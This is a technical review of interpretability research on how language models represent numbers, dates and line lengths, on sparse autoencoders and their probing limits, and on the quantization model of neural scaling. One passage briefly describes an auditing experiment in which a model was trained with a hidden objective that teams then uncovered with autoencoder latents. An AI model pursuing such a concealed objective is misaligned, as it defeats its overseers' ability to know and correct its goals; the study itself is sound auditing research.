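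To check that GPT-J uses this shape, they ran it on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number, and measured how much the score of the intended answer rose. The true activation for the correct number raised it by 8.34. The helix, which keeps only what the nine quantities can express, raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the nine leading principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just anything. Principal components did better than the helix on integer division, on multiplication by 1.5 and on solving *x* − *a* = 0, which suggests that the activations contain further structure.

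Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds with the clock algorithm. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for *a* + *b*, and later MLPs convert this into an answer. The evidence for the beginning and end of this process is good, but they could not find the step that combines the two helices, and only suppose that it uses trigonometric identities. This gap is substantial because the pizza algorithm showed that networks can add with circular representations in another way. They acknowledge that the clock may be one of several methods working together, and that the helix for the sum has less effect in Llama. In his MIT thesis, *Towards AI Safety via Interpretability and Oversight*, Kantamneni (2025) states the claim more strongly, describing the explanation as verified by causal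 interventions.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already reached a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They argue that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. In Llama3-8B, for example, one neuron is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. On 226 − 68, it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns in the inputs or the result, and 158 gets the highest score because many of them raise it.

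About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for nearly all of Llama3-8B's arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of these neurons to a heuristic, counting a match if the prompts that activated the neuron overlapped enough with those the heuristic applies to. They also found that, for each of the four operations, about 45 per cent of the important neurons were important for that operation alone. This is hard to reconcile with the clock, since a mechanism that adds by rotating forwards could subtract by rotating backwards.

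The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that is active whenever the answer ends in 2 is a heuristic, and it also follows a circle with period 10. The accounts differ on whether such neurons work together as parts of one procedure.

### Adding months in base 10

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced the whole calculation in Llama-3.1-8B, for dates as well as numbers. The model represents months and weekdays as circles but does not use these circles to add. When asked which month is six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

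The researchers located the addition by searching for small subspaces that they could swap between prompts with a predictable effect. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting month with more than 95 per cent success. Just after it, success fell by about 80 percentage points, but they could swap the answer instead. The same was true of weekdays and hours. If the model added by moving around the month circle, the circle should be present at the last token in that layer, but probes could not reliably find it at that token until layers 22 to 25.

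They then moved activations between tasks. Inserting the result of "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February. Inserting the result for six months after August into an ordinary sum gave 14, or sometimes 114, and never made a month more likely. Results for March as the third month and as the fifteenth gave different numbers, so the model had not yet converted the sum to a month. Even when it answered a month question incorrectly, it had often added correctly but failed at this conversion. In 63 per cent of the interventions on such questions, the inserted activation produced the right sum, such as 30 for twenty months after October.

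Feucht and colleagues also found circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did. They could use probes trained on ordinary sums to change the answers about months, but only after enlarging the signal tenfold, so other parts of the activation probably carry the sum too.

Just 28 neurons in layer 18 do most of the adding. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while removing all the other neurons in that layer's MLP cut it only to 86. Each of the 28 follows a simple pattern, much like a heuristic. For example, one is active when an even and an odd number give an odd sum. But the neurons also form groups, one for each period, and the outputs of a group add up to an arrow that points to the correct remainder. For 18 + 4, the groups with periods 5 and 20 both point to a remainder of 2, and the answer has to match both remainders. Removing only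 the two neurons for odd and even made the model more likely to give the numbers next to the right answer.

This model, then, seems to use an algorithm to combine heuristics. The result covers one model and one type of question, and the researchers did not work out how the model turns 14 into February. Still, it undercuts the natural assumption that a model adds months on the same circle it stores them on, since a model can use circles of other sizes for the addition.

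### Why the months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain the month circle without any reference to arithmetic. They start from how often words occur near each other. Let *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ be the frequencies of two words and *P*ᵢⱼ the frequency with which they occur together. Their matrix *M* has the entries

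*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ),

which are zero for unrelated words and positive for words that attract each other. Static word embeddings essentially consist of the leading eigenvectors of this matrix. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix merely multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue. Each word's coordinates are its entries in these lists, scaled by the square root of the eigenvalue's size.

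Now suppose that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar, and call it *c*₀ for a month with itself, *c*₁ for neighbours, and so on up to *c*₆. The row for January is

*c*₀, *c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃, *c*₄, *c*₅, *c*₆, *c*₅, *c*₄, *c*₃, *c*₂, *c*₁

and every later row is the one above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry returning to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant.

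To find its eigenvectors, number the months from 0 to 11, choose a whole number *n*, and give month *j* the value cos(30°*nj*). Multiplying this list by the matrix gives, for month *i*, a weighted sum of all twelve values. The months *d* places before and after *i* have the same weight, so together they contribute

*c*_d [cos(30°*n*(*i* + *d*)) + cos(30°*n*(*i* − *d*))] = 2*c*_d cos(30°*nd*) × cos(30°*ni*).

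The last factor is the original value for month *i*, and nothing else on the right depends on *i*. The matrix has therefore multiplied the whole list by

λₙ = *c*₀ + 2[*c*₁ cos(30°*n*) + *c*₂ cos(60°*n*) + … + *c*₅ cos(150°*n*)] + *c*₆ cos(180°*n*).

The same calculation with sines gives the same constant. For *n* from 1 to 5, sines and cosines thus come in pairs with equal eigenvalues, and each pair gives month *j* coordinates proportional to

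√λₙ (cos 30°*nj*, sin 30°*nj*).

For *n* = 1 these are twelve evenly spaced points on a circle, in calendar order.

The pair with the largest eigenvalue dominates. If *c*₀ is 1 and the entries halve with each further month, λ₁ is 1.98, λ₂ is 0.98, λ₃ is 0.61, and the rest are smaller. λ₀ is larger, but its list has the same value for every month, so subtracting the average removes it. The circle, which comes from the pair for *n* = 1, then accounts for about 44 per cent of the variation among the months. The pair for *n* = 2 goes round twice a year and adds a ripple to the circle.

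Karkada and colleagues found this pattern in word embeddings they trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of the language model Gemma 2 2B. The main exception was *May*, which the word embeddings misplace because it is also a verb. Their proof applies only to word embeddings, so for language models the only evidence is that the activations match the pattern.

The circle also remained after all the information about which months occur together was deleted, because many other words are seasonal. *Ski* appears more often near *December* than near *August*, and *beach* appears more often near *August*. If time of year affects thousands of words, the eigenvalues it produces are large, and changing the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly alters them. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but number words did not recover it.

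Years do not wrap around, so their matrix is not circulant. If the association between two years falls exponentially with the gap between them, the eigenvectors are still sines and cosines, but a whole number of waves no longer fits into the range. The leading pair traces an open loop, and later ones add ripples. In the Wikipedia embeddings, this curve has kinks at the two world wars because the many articles about them make those years unlike the others.

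The theory also explains why a linear probe can read a date or a position from such curves. The probe only has to add up waves until they approximate a straight line. For positions *x* between −1 and 1,

*x* = (2/π)(sin π*x* − ½ sin 2π*x* + ⅓ sin 3π*x* − …).

The first wave gives an R² of 0.61, the first five 0.89 and the first ten 0.94. Karkada and colleagues prove that, on an evenly spaced grid that wraps round, the squared error falls roughly in proportion to *r*^(−1/*D*), where *r* is the number of components the probe can use and *D* is the number of dimensions of what it predicts. Halving the squared error therefore takes about twice as many components for dates and four times as many for a map. Places are not evenly spaced, but for the 48 contiguous US states the leading patterns in the embeddings and in Gemma also vary slowly across the map, as the theory predicts. We should therefore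 expect word statistics to produce high scores for latitude and longitude, as Barenholtz's results with static vectors also suggest.

### A curve that a model does use

We can know where a shape in a model's representations comes from without knowing whether the model uses it. Static word embeddings arrange the months in a circle but compute nothing, so the circle alone cannot be evidence of a calculation. But a language model that learns a circle from its training text could still use it to calculate.

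The best example of a model computing with a curved shape comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), in which Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding a space and the word *tin* brings the line to 46, which fits, but adding a space and *aluminum* brings it to 51, which does not. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to keep track of how many characters are in the line.

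The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than a straight line, even though a linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. Six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variance in these averages. The curve is a compromise between a straight line, which would place neighbouring counts too close together to distinguish reliably, and a separate dimension for every count, which would take up too much space. Word co-occurrence alone cannot produce the curve, because the same word can appear anywhere in a line. Attention heads in the early layers build it by adding up the lengths of the tokens.

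The width of the line lies on a similar curve, and the model compares the two by rotation. A single circle shows the principle. If the count is at angle *x* and the width at angle *y*, and an attention head turns the count by a fixed angle δ, the inner product of the two points is

cos(*x* + δ − *y*),

which is largest when the width is exactly δ ahead of the count. The head therefore responds most strongly when a certain number of characters remain. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate. The model stores this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that do not.

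Gurnee and colleagues tested this by removing the subspace that contains the count. Doing so greatly increased the model's loss where the next token was a line break, but had little effect elsewhere. In the 42-character *aluminum* example, they also replaced the representation of the count with the average representation for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Finally, they used their understanding of the heads to find character strings that disrupt the counting.

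This goes further than the work on dates and numbers, because the researchers identified the components that rotate the curve. They also chose a favourable problem, since the model does the task well and they knew in advance which quantities to look for. They warn that the method takes a lot of researchers' time and becomes difficult for concepts that nobody can put on a numerical scale.

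## Sparse autoencoders and the group's tests of them

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, whereas a linear probe can only find properties that researchers have labels for. Researchers train the autoencoder on a model's activations and then look through the directions it has learned. They found the circles of weekdays and months in GPT-2 this way. Many hoped that sparse autoencoders would list every concept a language model uses. Members of Tegmark's group mapped the geometry of the learned directions, measured what the autoencoders leave out, and tested whether they help with a practical task.

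### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

The encoder turns an activation **x** into a long list of coefficients, *f*₁ to *f*ₘ, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each coefficient by a fixed direction and adds up the results, along with a constant vector **b**:

**x̂** = *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f*ₘ**d**ₘ + **b**.

Researchers call each coefficient with its direction a latent, and the whole set of directions the dictionary. The activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, have fewer than 5,000 numbers, but the published autoencoders for it have between about 16,000 and a million latents. With so many directions available, there are countless ways to write an activation as a sum. Training therefore puts a price on every latent in use:

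loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ × (number of nonzero coefficients).

Some versions penalise the sum of the coefficients instead, or fix the number of active latents in advance.

Suppose activations have two coordinates, λ is 1, and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals 3(1, 0) + 4(0, 1), which uses two latents and gives a loss of 2. It also equals 5(0.6, 0.8), which uses one latent and gives a loss of 1. For the activation (3.1, 4), that single latent leaves an error of 0.1 in one coordinate and gives a loss of 1.01, which is still lower than the loss of an exact description with two latents. The penalty thus favours specific directions, but it also makes the autoencoder drop small parts of an activation.

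One of about 131,000 latents in an autoencoder for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B is active on the phrase "living room". In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had a language model describe this latent, and the model's description was "mentions of living rooms".

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) list four assumptions behind the method: a model computes many features of its input, each feature has its own direction, the model adds the directions of the active features together, and only a few features are active at once. If all four hold, the dictionary should match the model's features and list the variables the model computes with. Researchers could then work out how one variable affects another, as MIPS does with the decoded bits of tiny networks. Circular features fit the second assumption poorly, because a circle spans two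 dimensions.

### Parallelograms, lobes and a cucumber

If the dictionary does list a model's concepts, related concepts might be arranged in a regular way. Li and colleagues looked for such an arrangement at three scales in Gemma-2-2b, a smaller model from the same family.

At the smallest scale, the researchers looked for parallelograms. In word embeddings, for example, *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen* form a rough parallelogram because the step from *man* to *woman* is about the same as the step from *king* to *queen*. Li and colleagues computed the differences between all pairs of dictionary directions and grouped similar ones, but found mostly noise. They then examined the model's activations for pairs of words with a known relation, such as Austria and Vienna or Switzerland and Bern. Word length was the largest source of variation in the differences between paired words, and "Switzerland"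 is much longer than the other three words. Removing such distractions with linear discriminant analysis made the parallelograms much cleaner.

However, this method uses the labels to pick the projection that best separates the known relations, so some improvement is guaranteed. A fair control would fit the projection to some word pairs and test it on others, or repeat the procedure with shuffled labels. Also, the clean parallelograms come from activations, so they don't show that the dictionary contains any.

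The evidence is better at the middle scale, where Li and colleagues asked whether latents that are active in the same texts also point in similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, cut them into blocks of 256 tokens, and recorded which of some 16,000 latents were active in each block. The measure that worked best was the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. If two latents are both active in 8 of 100 blocks, each is active alone in 2, and neither is active in 88, then

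φ = (8 × 88 − 2 × 2) / √(10 × 90 × 10 × 90) ≈ 0.78.

Li and colleagues used these scores to sort the latents into groups, which they call lobes, without using the latents' directions. When they used two lobes, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. Adding a third lobe separated the prose into short messages and dialogue in one lobe and scientific papers in another.

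A classifier could predict a latent's lobe from its direction alone, and groups based on direction overlapped with the lobes. Li and colleagues found that the classifier's result was 74 standard deviations from what random directions gave, and the overlap was 954 standard deviations from what shuffled group labels gave. That rules out chance, but random directions are a weak control. The lobes may reflect the statistics of text rather than a division of labour inside the model, so an autoencoder trained on static word embeddings would be a more demanding comparison.

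At the largest scale, Li and colleagues compared the whole cloud of directions with a Gaussian cloud equally wide along every axis. The real cloud is wider along some axes than others, and its variances fall off roughly as a power law, a shape they call a "fractal cucumber". The slope is −0.47 in layer 12, −0.24 in layer 0 and −0.25 in layer 24, so the variance along the hundredth-widest axis is about a ninth of the variance along the widest in layer 12, and about a third in layer 0. They suggest that the middle layers may compress information, but they do not explain where any of the structure comes from.

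### The part that autoencoders miss

Leo Gao and colleagues had found that as sparse autoencoders get larger, their reconstruction error levels off above zero. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this error, the activation **x** minus its reconstruction **x̂**, in two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations, fitted linear regressions from **x** to the error on 150,000 of them, and tested the regressions on the rest.

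The regressions explained 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the remainder, depending on the autoencoder. The remainder's squared length was even easier to predict. Outside the first and last few layers, a single direction in **x** usually explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in that length.

For example, suppose an activation (*a*, *b*, *c*) holds three features on perpendicular axes, and the autoencoder has learned only the first two. The remainder is (0, 0, *c*), which is a linear function of the activation. If *c* is always either 0 or 2, its squared length is 0 or 4, which equals 2*c* and is therefore linear too. So one would expect a predictable remainder if the autoencoder had not yet learned some of the features, in which case a larger dictionary should help.

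A larger dictionary shrank the part of the remainder that the regression could predict. In the middle layers, the other part stayed about the same size when the number of latents grew and the number active at once stayed fixed. Engels and colleagues call this part nonlinear error and suspect that the autoencoder itself introduces much of it. They trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear part, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. Leaving out either part raised the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to the part's size.

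A better method of choosing coefficients reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but hardly changed the nonlinear part. This makes it doubtful that scaling alone can complete the dictionary, although the nonlinear part shrank a little in some other layers. The interpretation of the two parts is less certain than the measurements. Engels and colleagues checked it on artificial activations with known amounts of added noise. Their estimates tracked the noise closely when they built the activations from an autoencoder's own latents, but the method did not work as expected when they used random directions.

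### How curved features could use up the dictionary

A larger autoencoder might also waste its extra latents on features it already represents. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle. Those with more latents divided the circle into shorter arcs, and each extra latent reduced the loss slightly. If a circle is common enough in the data, this slight improvement can lower the total loss more than learning a new but rare feature.

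To find out when this happens, they treated training as the problem of dividing *N* latents among features. Let the *i*-th most common feature occur with a frequency proportional to *i*^−(1+α), and let the loss on a feature with *n* latents fall as *n*^(−β). The best division then gives feature *i* a number of latents proportional to

*i*^(−γ), where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β).

If β is larger than α, γ is below 1 and the number of features learned grows in proportion to *N*. If β is smaller than α, a few common features take up a fixed share of the latents however large the autoencoder becomes, and the number of features learned grows only as *N*^(1/γ). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for instance, the most common feature would take up about a third of the latents, and increasing the number of latents tenfold would increase the number of features learned only fivefold. In a simulation where only the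 most common feature was a manifold, an autoencoder with 100 million latents learned 3 million features.

These values of α and β are plausible. The frequencies of latents in two published Gemma autoencoders suggest an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, and Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. But real features also vary in strength, which spreads the points inwards and outwards from the sphere. When the researchers added such variation, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. They also found few near-duplicate directions in the Gemma autoencoders, where heavy tiling should produce many. They leave open whether real autoencoders have this problem.

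*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that in practice autoencoders break manifolds up into many local, partly redundant latents. This doesn't settle how many latents they waste, but it is evidence against treating each latent as one of the model's units. For example, a latent for a short arc of the year describes only a small part of the month circle.

### Probes built from latents

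Even an incomplete dictionary could be useful for building classifiers. If its latents match real concepts, a classifier that uses a few of them should need less data than one that must learn a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They worked mainly with layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

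For each dataset, the researchers chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this with five standard methods applied to the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small MLP.

Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and only then looks at its test score, since choosing by test score would reward luck. They compared a practitioner who has the latent-based probes with one who does not. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner who had them chose one on 14 of the 113 datasets and scored slightly worse on average than the one who did not.

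The harder conditions were meant to favour the latents:

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Average result for latent-based probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent of examples in one class | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No gain over logistic regression |
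| Shifted data | Eight datasets with altered test examples | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data does not resemble the test data, so the researchers compared one latent-based probe directly with logistic regression.

The "living room" latent shows one way these probes fail. It identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. The latent is not active on the French phrase. Its description was accurate for English text, but the latent represents something narrower than the concept of a living room.

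### Why stronger baselines changed the verdict

In 2024, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that probes on latents did slightly better than probes on raw activations. They used a single dataset, and their probes took the highest value that each latent, or each coordinate of the raw activations, reached anywhere in the prompt.

Taking the maximum across tokens puts the raw activations at a disadvantage. A latent's maximum indicates that its concept appeared somewhere in the text, but a single coordinate of a raw activation usually has no meaning of its own. If two tokens have the activations (3, −3) and (−3, 3), taking the maximum of each coordinate gives (3, 3), which resembles neither.

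Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced the effect. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, the latents outperformed the baselines on 2.2 per cent of the datasets. When only the latents could draw on the whole prompt, that figure rose to 19.6 per cent of 60 datasets. The researchers then gave the baselines a probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, and the figure fell to 8.7 per cent.

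The same thing happened when they used latents to find faults in datasets. In a set of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a latent that separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82 was active mainly on punctuation, which revealed that the machine-written texts ended in a full stop more often. A plain logistic regression also responded most strongly to punctuation. In a post about the project, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers write that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but that promising results kept disappearing once they looked for a strong baseline.

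Sparse autoencoders kept one advantage, on sentences whose labels were disputed. In a well-known collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25 per cent of the labels. On those sentences, a classifier using a single sparse autoencoder latent agreed with the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did, probably because a classifier with one input has little capacity to learn the labelling mistakes.

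Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar negative result when they tried to detect harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training data. Linear probes did better, and the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Neither result proves that the latents are not a model's real units, because even a perfect dictionary might give a probe only a mild advantage, as Kantamneni and colleagues point out.

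### Finding concepts that nobody has labelled

*Position* (2025) argues that these tests don't measure what autoencoders are good for. An autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody had in mind, such as an unsuspected bias in a model or an unknown predictor of illness, whereas a probe needs a concept to start from. On this view, the negative results apply only to known concepts.

Li and colleagues describe an experiment that supports this. Researchers trained a language model to have a hidden objective and challenged several teams to identify it. One team succeeded quickly by looking for latents that were active when the model received prompts about worrying behaviour, then reading the training examples that activated the same latents. But semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, was also a good baseline there. The logistic regression that responded to punctuation had also revealed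 a fault nobody was looking for, so other methods can make discoveries too. The clearest remaining advantage of autoencoders is that they split a difference between two sets of texts into many parts, while a probe gives only one direction.

Those parts are useful only if their descriptions can be trusted. One latent identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) raise a more general doubt in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variance. They also built autoencoders in which either the directions or the patterns of activity were restricted to random values. On real activations, these scored 0.87 for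 interpretability and 0.69 for probing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders.

This is a problem for discovery especially, because people judge what a latent represents mainly by whether they can interpret it. A discovery about a dataset is easier to defend, since anyone can count the full stops without using the autoencoder again. Testing a claim that a model computes with a certain concept requires an intervention, and the partly random autoencoders did just as well at causal editing, scoring 0.73 against 0.72 for the fully trained ones. Such an edit would be evidence that training had found one of the model's own variables only if it worked better than the same edit with a partly random latent.

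## Neural scaling laws explained by discrete skills

Members of Tegmark's group looked for a language model's basic units in its scaling law before they used sparse autoencoders to search for them in its activations. The scaling law describes how a model's loss falls as the model grows. The total loss falls so smoothly that researchers can predict it, yet individual abilities sometimes appear suddenly at a certain size. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tries to explain both patterns by proposing that models learn discrete skills.

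"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" supposes that networks learn in indivisible pieces, which it calls quanta after Planck's quanta of energy. A quantum might be a single fact or the skill of continuing a numbered list. A network has either learned a quantum or not, and its loss depends only on which ones it has learned. Networks learn the most useful quanta first, so a larger network learns everything a smaller one does, and more. The paper also assumes that the frequencies with which the quanta are useful follow a power law.

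### From use frequencies to a scaling law

Number the quanta from the most used to the least. The probability that quantum *k* helps to predict a randomly chosen token is then

*p*ₖ = *k*^(−(1+α)) / ζ(1+α),

where the constant ζ(1+α) = 1 + 2^(−(1+α)) + 3^(−(1+α)) + … makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that every token depends on exactly one quantum, and that learning this quantum lowers the loss on the token from *b* to *a*. A network that has learned the first *n* quanta has the average loss

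*L*ₙ = *a* + (*b* − *a*)(*p*ₙ₊₁ + *p*ₙ₊₂ + …).

The sum in brackets is the share of tokens whose quantum is still missing. For large *n* it is close to the area under the curve *k*^(−(1+α)) from *n* to infinity, divided by ζ(1+α). That area is *n*^(−α)/α, so

*L*ₙ − *a* ≈ (*b* − *a*) *n*^(−α) / [α ζ(1+α)].

The left side is the reducible loss, the part that further learning can remove. It falls as a power law in the number of quanta.

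With α = 1, the frequencies fall as 1/*k*² and the constant is about 1.645. The most common quantum helps with 61 per cent of tokens, the second with 15 per cent and the third with 7 per cent. The unlearned share is about 5.8 per cent after a model learns 10 quanta and 0.6 per cent after it learns 100, so learning ten times as many quanta cuts the reducible loss to about a tenth.

Language models seem to have a much smaller α, near 0.08. At that value, learning ten times as many quanta cuts the reducible loss by only about 17 per cent (10^(−0.08) ≈ 0.83). The most common quantum helps with about 8 per cent of tokens, and a model that has learned a million quanta still has almost a third of its reducible loss left.

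To turn quanta into parameters, Michaud and colleagues assume that each quantum takes up the same number of parameters. A network with ten times the parameters then learns ten times the quanta, and the parameter exponent is simply α. For data, they assume that a network needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it. Among *D* training examples, quantum *k* occurs about *Dp*ₖ times, so the last quantum that the network learns satisfies *Dp*ₙ = τ. Since *p*ₙ is proportional to *n*^(−(1+α)),

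*n* ∝ (*D*/τ)^(1/(1+α)), and so *L*ₙ − *a* ∝ *D*^(−α/(1+α)).

This agrees with the exponent in the paper. When α = 1, the exponent is one half, so reducing the loss to a tenth takes a hundred times the data but only ten times the parameters. The paper derives the same exponent for training steps by assuming that the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

In this picture, the scarcer resource sets the number of quanta. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real training is more flexible, because larger networks also learn more from the same data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the two limits to motivate a single formula in which the benefit of a larger model depends on the amount of unique data.

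### Sudden steps that add up to a smooth curve

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on a dataset they built to fit it, called multitask sparse parity. Each input is a string of 600 bits. The first 500 indicate which of 500 tasks to solve, and the other 100 are random. Each task uses its own set of three bits from those 100, and the correct answer is their parity, which is 0 if an even number of the three are 1s and 1 if an odd number are. For example, if a task uses bits 4, 31 and 77, and these are 1, 0 and 1, the answer is 0. The network receives only inputs and answers, so it has to learn which bits matter for each task. The researchers set α to 0.4, which makes the most common task about 630 times as common as the hundredth most common.

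They trained multilayer perceptrons with one hidden layer. On any single task, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped suddenly, as in grokking. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of task frequency, and the average loss over all tasks fell smoothly. The same pattern appeared when they compared networks with 10 to 500 neurons, or training sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples.

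The exponents matched the theory less well. For training steps, the theory predicts 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, but the measured value was about 0.45. Rare tasks took less time to learn than expected, with learning times proportional to *p*^(−0.81) instead of *p*^(−1). This raises the prediction to 0.4/(1.4 × 0.81), or about 0.35, which explains only part of the gap. The limited number of tasks may explain some of the rest, because the theory assumes infinitely many quanta, while a network that has learned nearly all 500 tasks has almost no loss left.

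Parity also favours sudden learning. A network that knows two of the three bits still has only an even chance of guessing the answer, so it gains nothing from partial progress. In much of language, partial knowledge does help. For example, a model that knows only that the next word is a noun can already make a better guess. The tasks are also independent by design, although the network has to share its neurons among them. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) suggests that this sharing does little harm here, because networks learn frequent skills so much sooner than rare ones that the skills hardly interact.

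### Looking for quanta in a language model

For real text, Michaud and colleagues used seven models from the open Pythia family, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters outside the embeddings. They measured the loss on about 10 million tokens from The Pile, the text collection the models had been trained on. The mean loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083 across the six smallest models, but the largest model did not fit the trend.

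On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Borrowing terms from genetics, Michaud and colleagues call a token monogenic if it depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on many. This distinction lets the hypothesis account for gradual improvement but makes it harder to refute, since enough small steps can imitate any gradual curve. The researchers say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. They also had only one training run for each size, so some of the sudden drops could be noise.

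They then tried to find individual quanta by clustering gradients. The gradient for a token has one number per weight, which measures how much a small change in that weight would affect the loss on that token. If a model uses the same mechanism to predict two tokens, their gradients should point in similar directions. The researchers computed gradients in the smallest Pythia model for 10,000 tokens from The Pile's test set. They kept only tokens that the model predicted with a probability above about 90 per cent, and left out many that it could have copied from earlier in the text. A standard algorithm then grouped the tokens by the similarity of their gradients.

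Many of the 400 groups were coherent. One contained tokens that continue a numerical sequence, although the correct number differed from case to case. In most groups the predicted token was always the same, usually for a consistent reason.

If the size of a group reflects how often its quantum is useful, sizes should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. Michaud and colleagues measured −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more. That may understate the error, since the method gave about −1.1 on the parity data, where the true exponent was −1.4. The clustering also assumes that every token is monogenic, which they think is probably unrealistic. The groups are therefore more useful as a source of candidate skills than as a test of the power law.

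### Skills that wait their turn

The high exponent for training steps in the parity experiments may come from the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Physics of Skill Learning* that the quantization model usually underestimates this exponent. They trained a network on two parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times as long expected if learning time were inversely proportional to frequency. Rapid progress on the rarer task began only when the network had finished learning the common one, which they call the Domino effect.

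Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a rare skill produces only small changes. Adam, the optimizer in these experiments, partly evens out the sizes of the changes, and an extreme version called SignGD uses only the sign of each gradient component. Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradients are (0.9, −0.9) for a common skill and (−0.1, −0.1) for a rare one. Their sum is (0.8, −1.0), which has signs (+, −). A step based on these signs improves the common skill, but its two effects on the rare skill cancel. Once the network has learned the common skill, that skill's gradient disappears and the signs become (−, −). The steps for the rare skill are then as large as those for the common skill were.

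In the Domino model, a network learns skills one at a time, in order of frequency, and each takes the same number of steps. The number of learned skills is then proportional to the number of steps, and the step exponent is α instead of α/(1+α). At α = 0.4, this raises the predicted exponent from 0.29 to 0.4. (*Physics of Skill Learning* uses α for the exponent of the frequencies, which is 1+α here, so it writes the two predictions as α − 1 and (α − 1)/α.) When Liu and colleagues varied Adam's settings in new parity experiments, the settings that worked best tended to give exponents between the two predictions.

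Results from language models are mixed. For the Chinchilla models of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, the parameter exponent is about 0.34. From this, the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.34/1.34, or about 0.25, while the Domino model predicts 0.34. DeepMind's fit gave 0.28, but a later analysis of the same results gave 0.37. For Pythia, the quantization model predicts a step exponent of 0.077, but Michaud and colleagues measured 0.037 to 0.06. Both models overestimate this exponent, the Domino model by slightly more.

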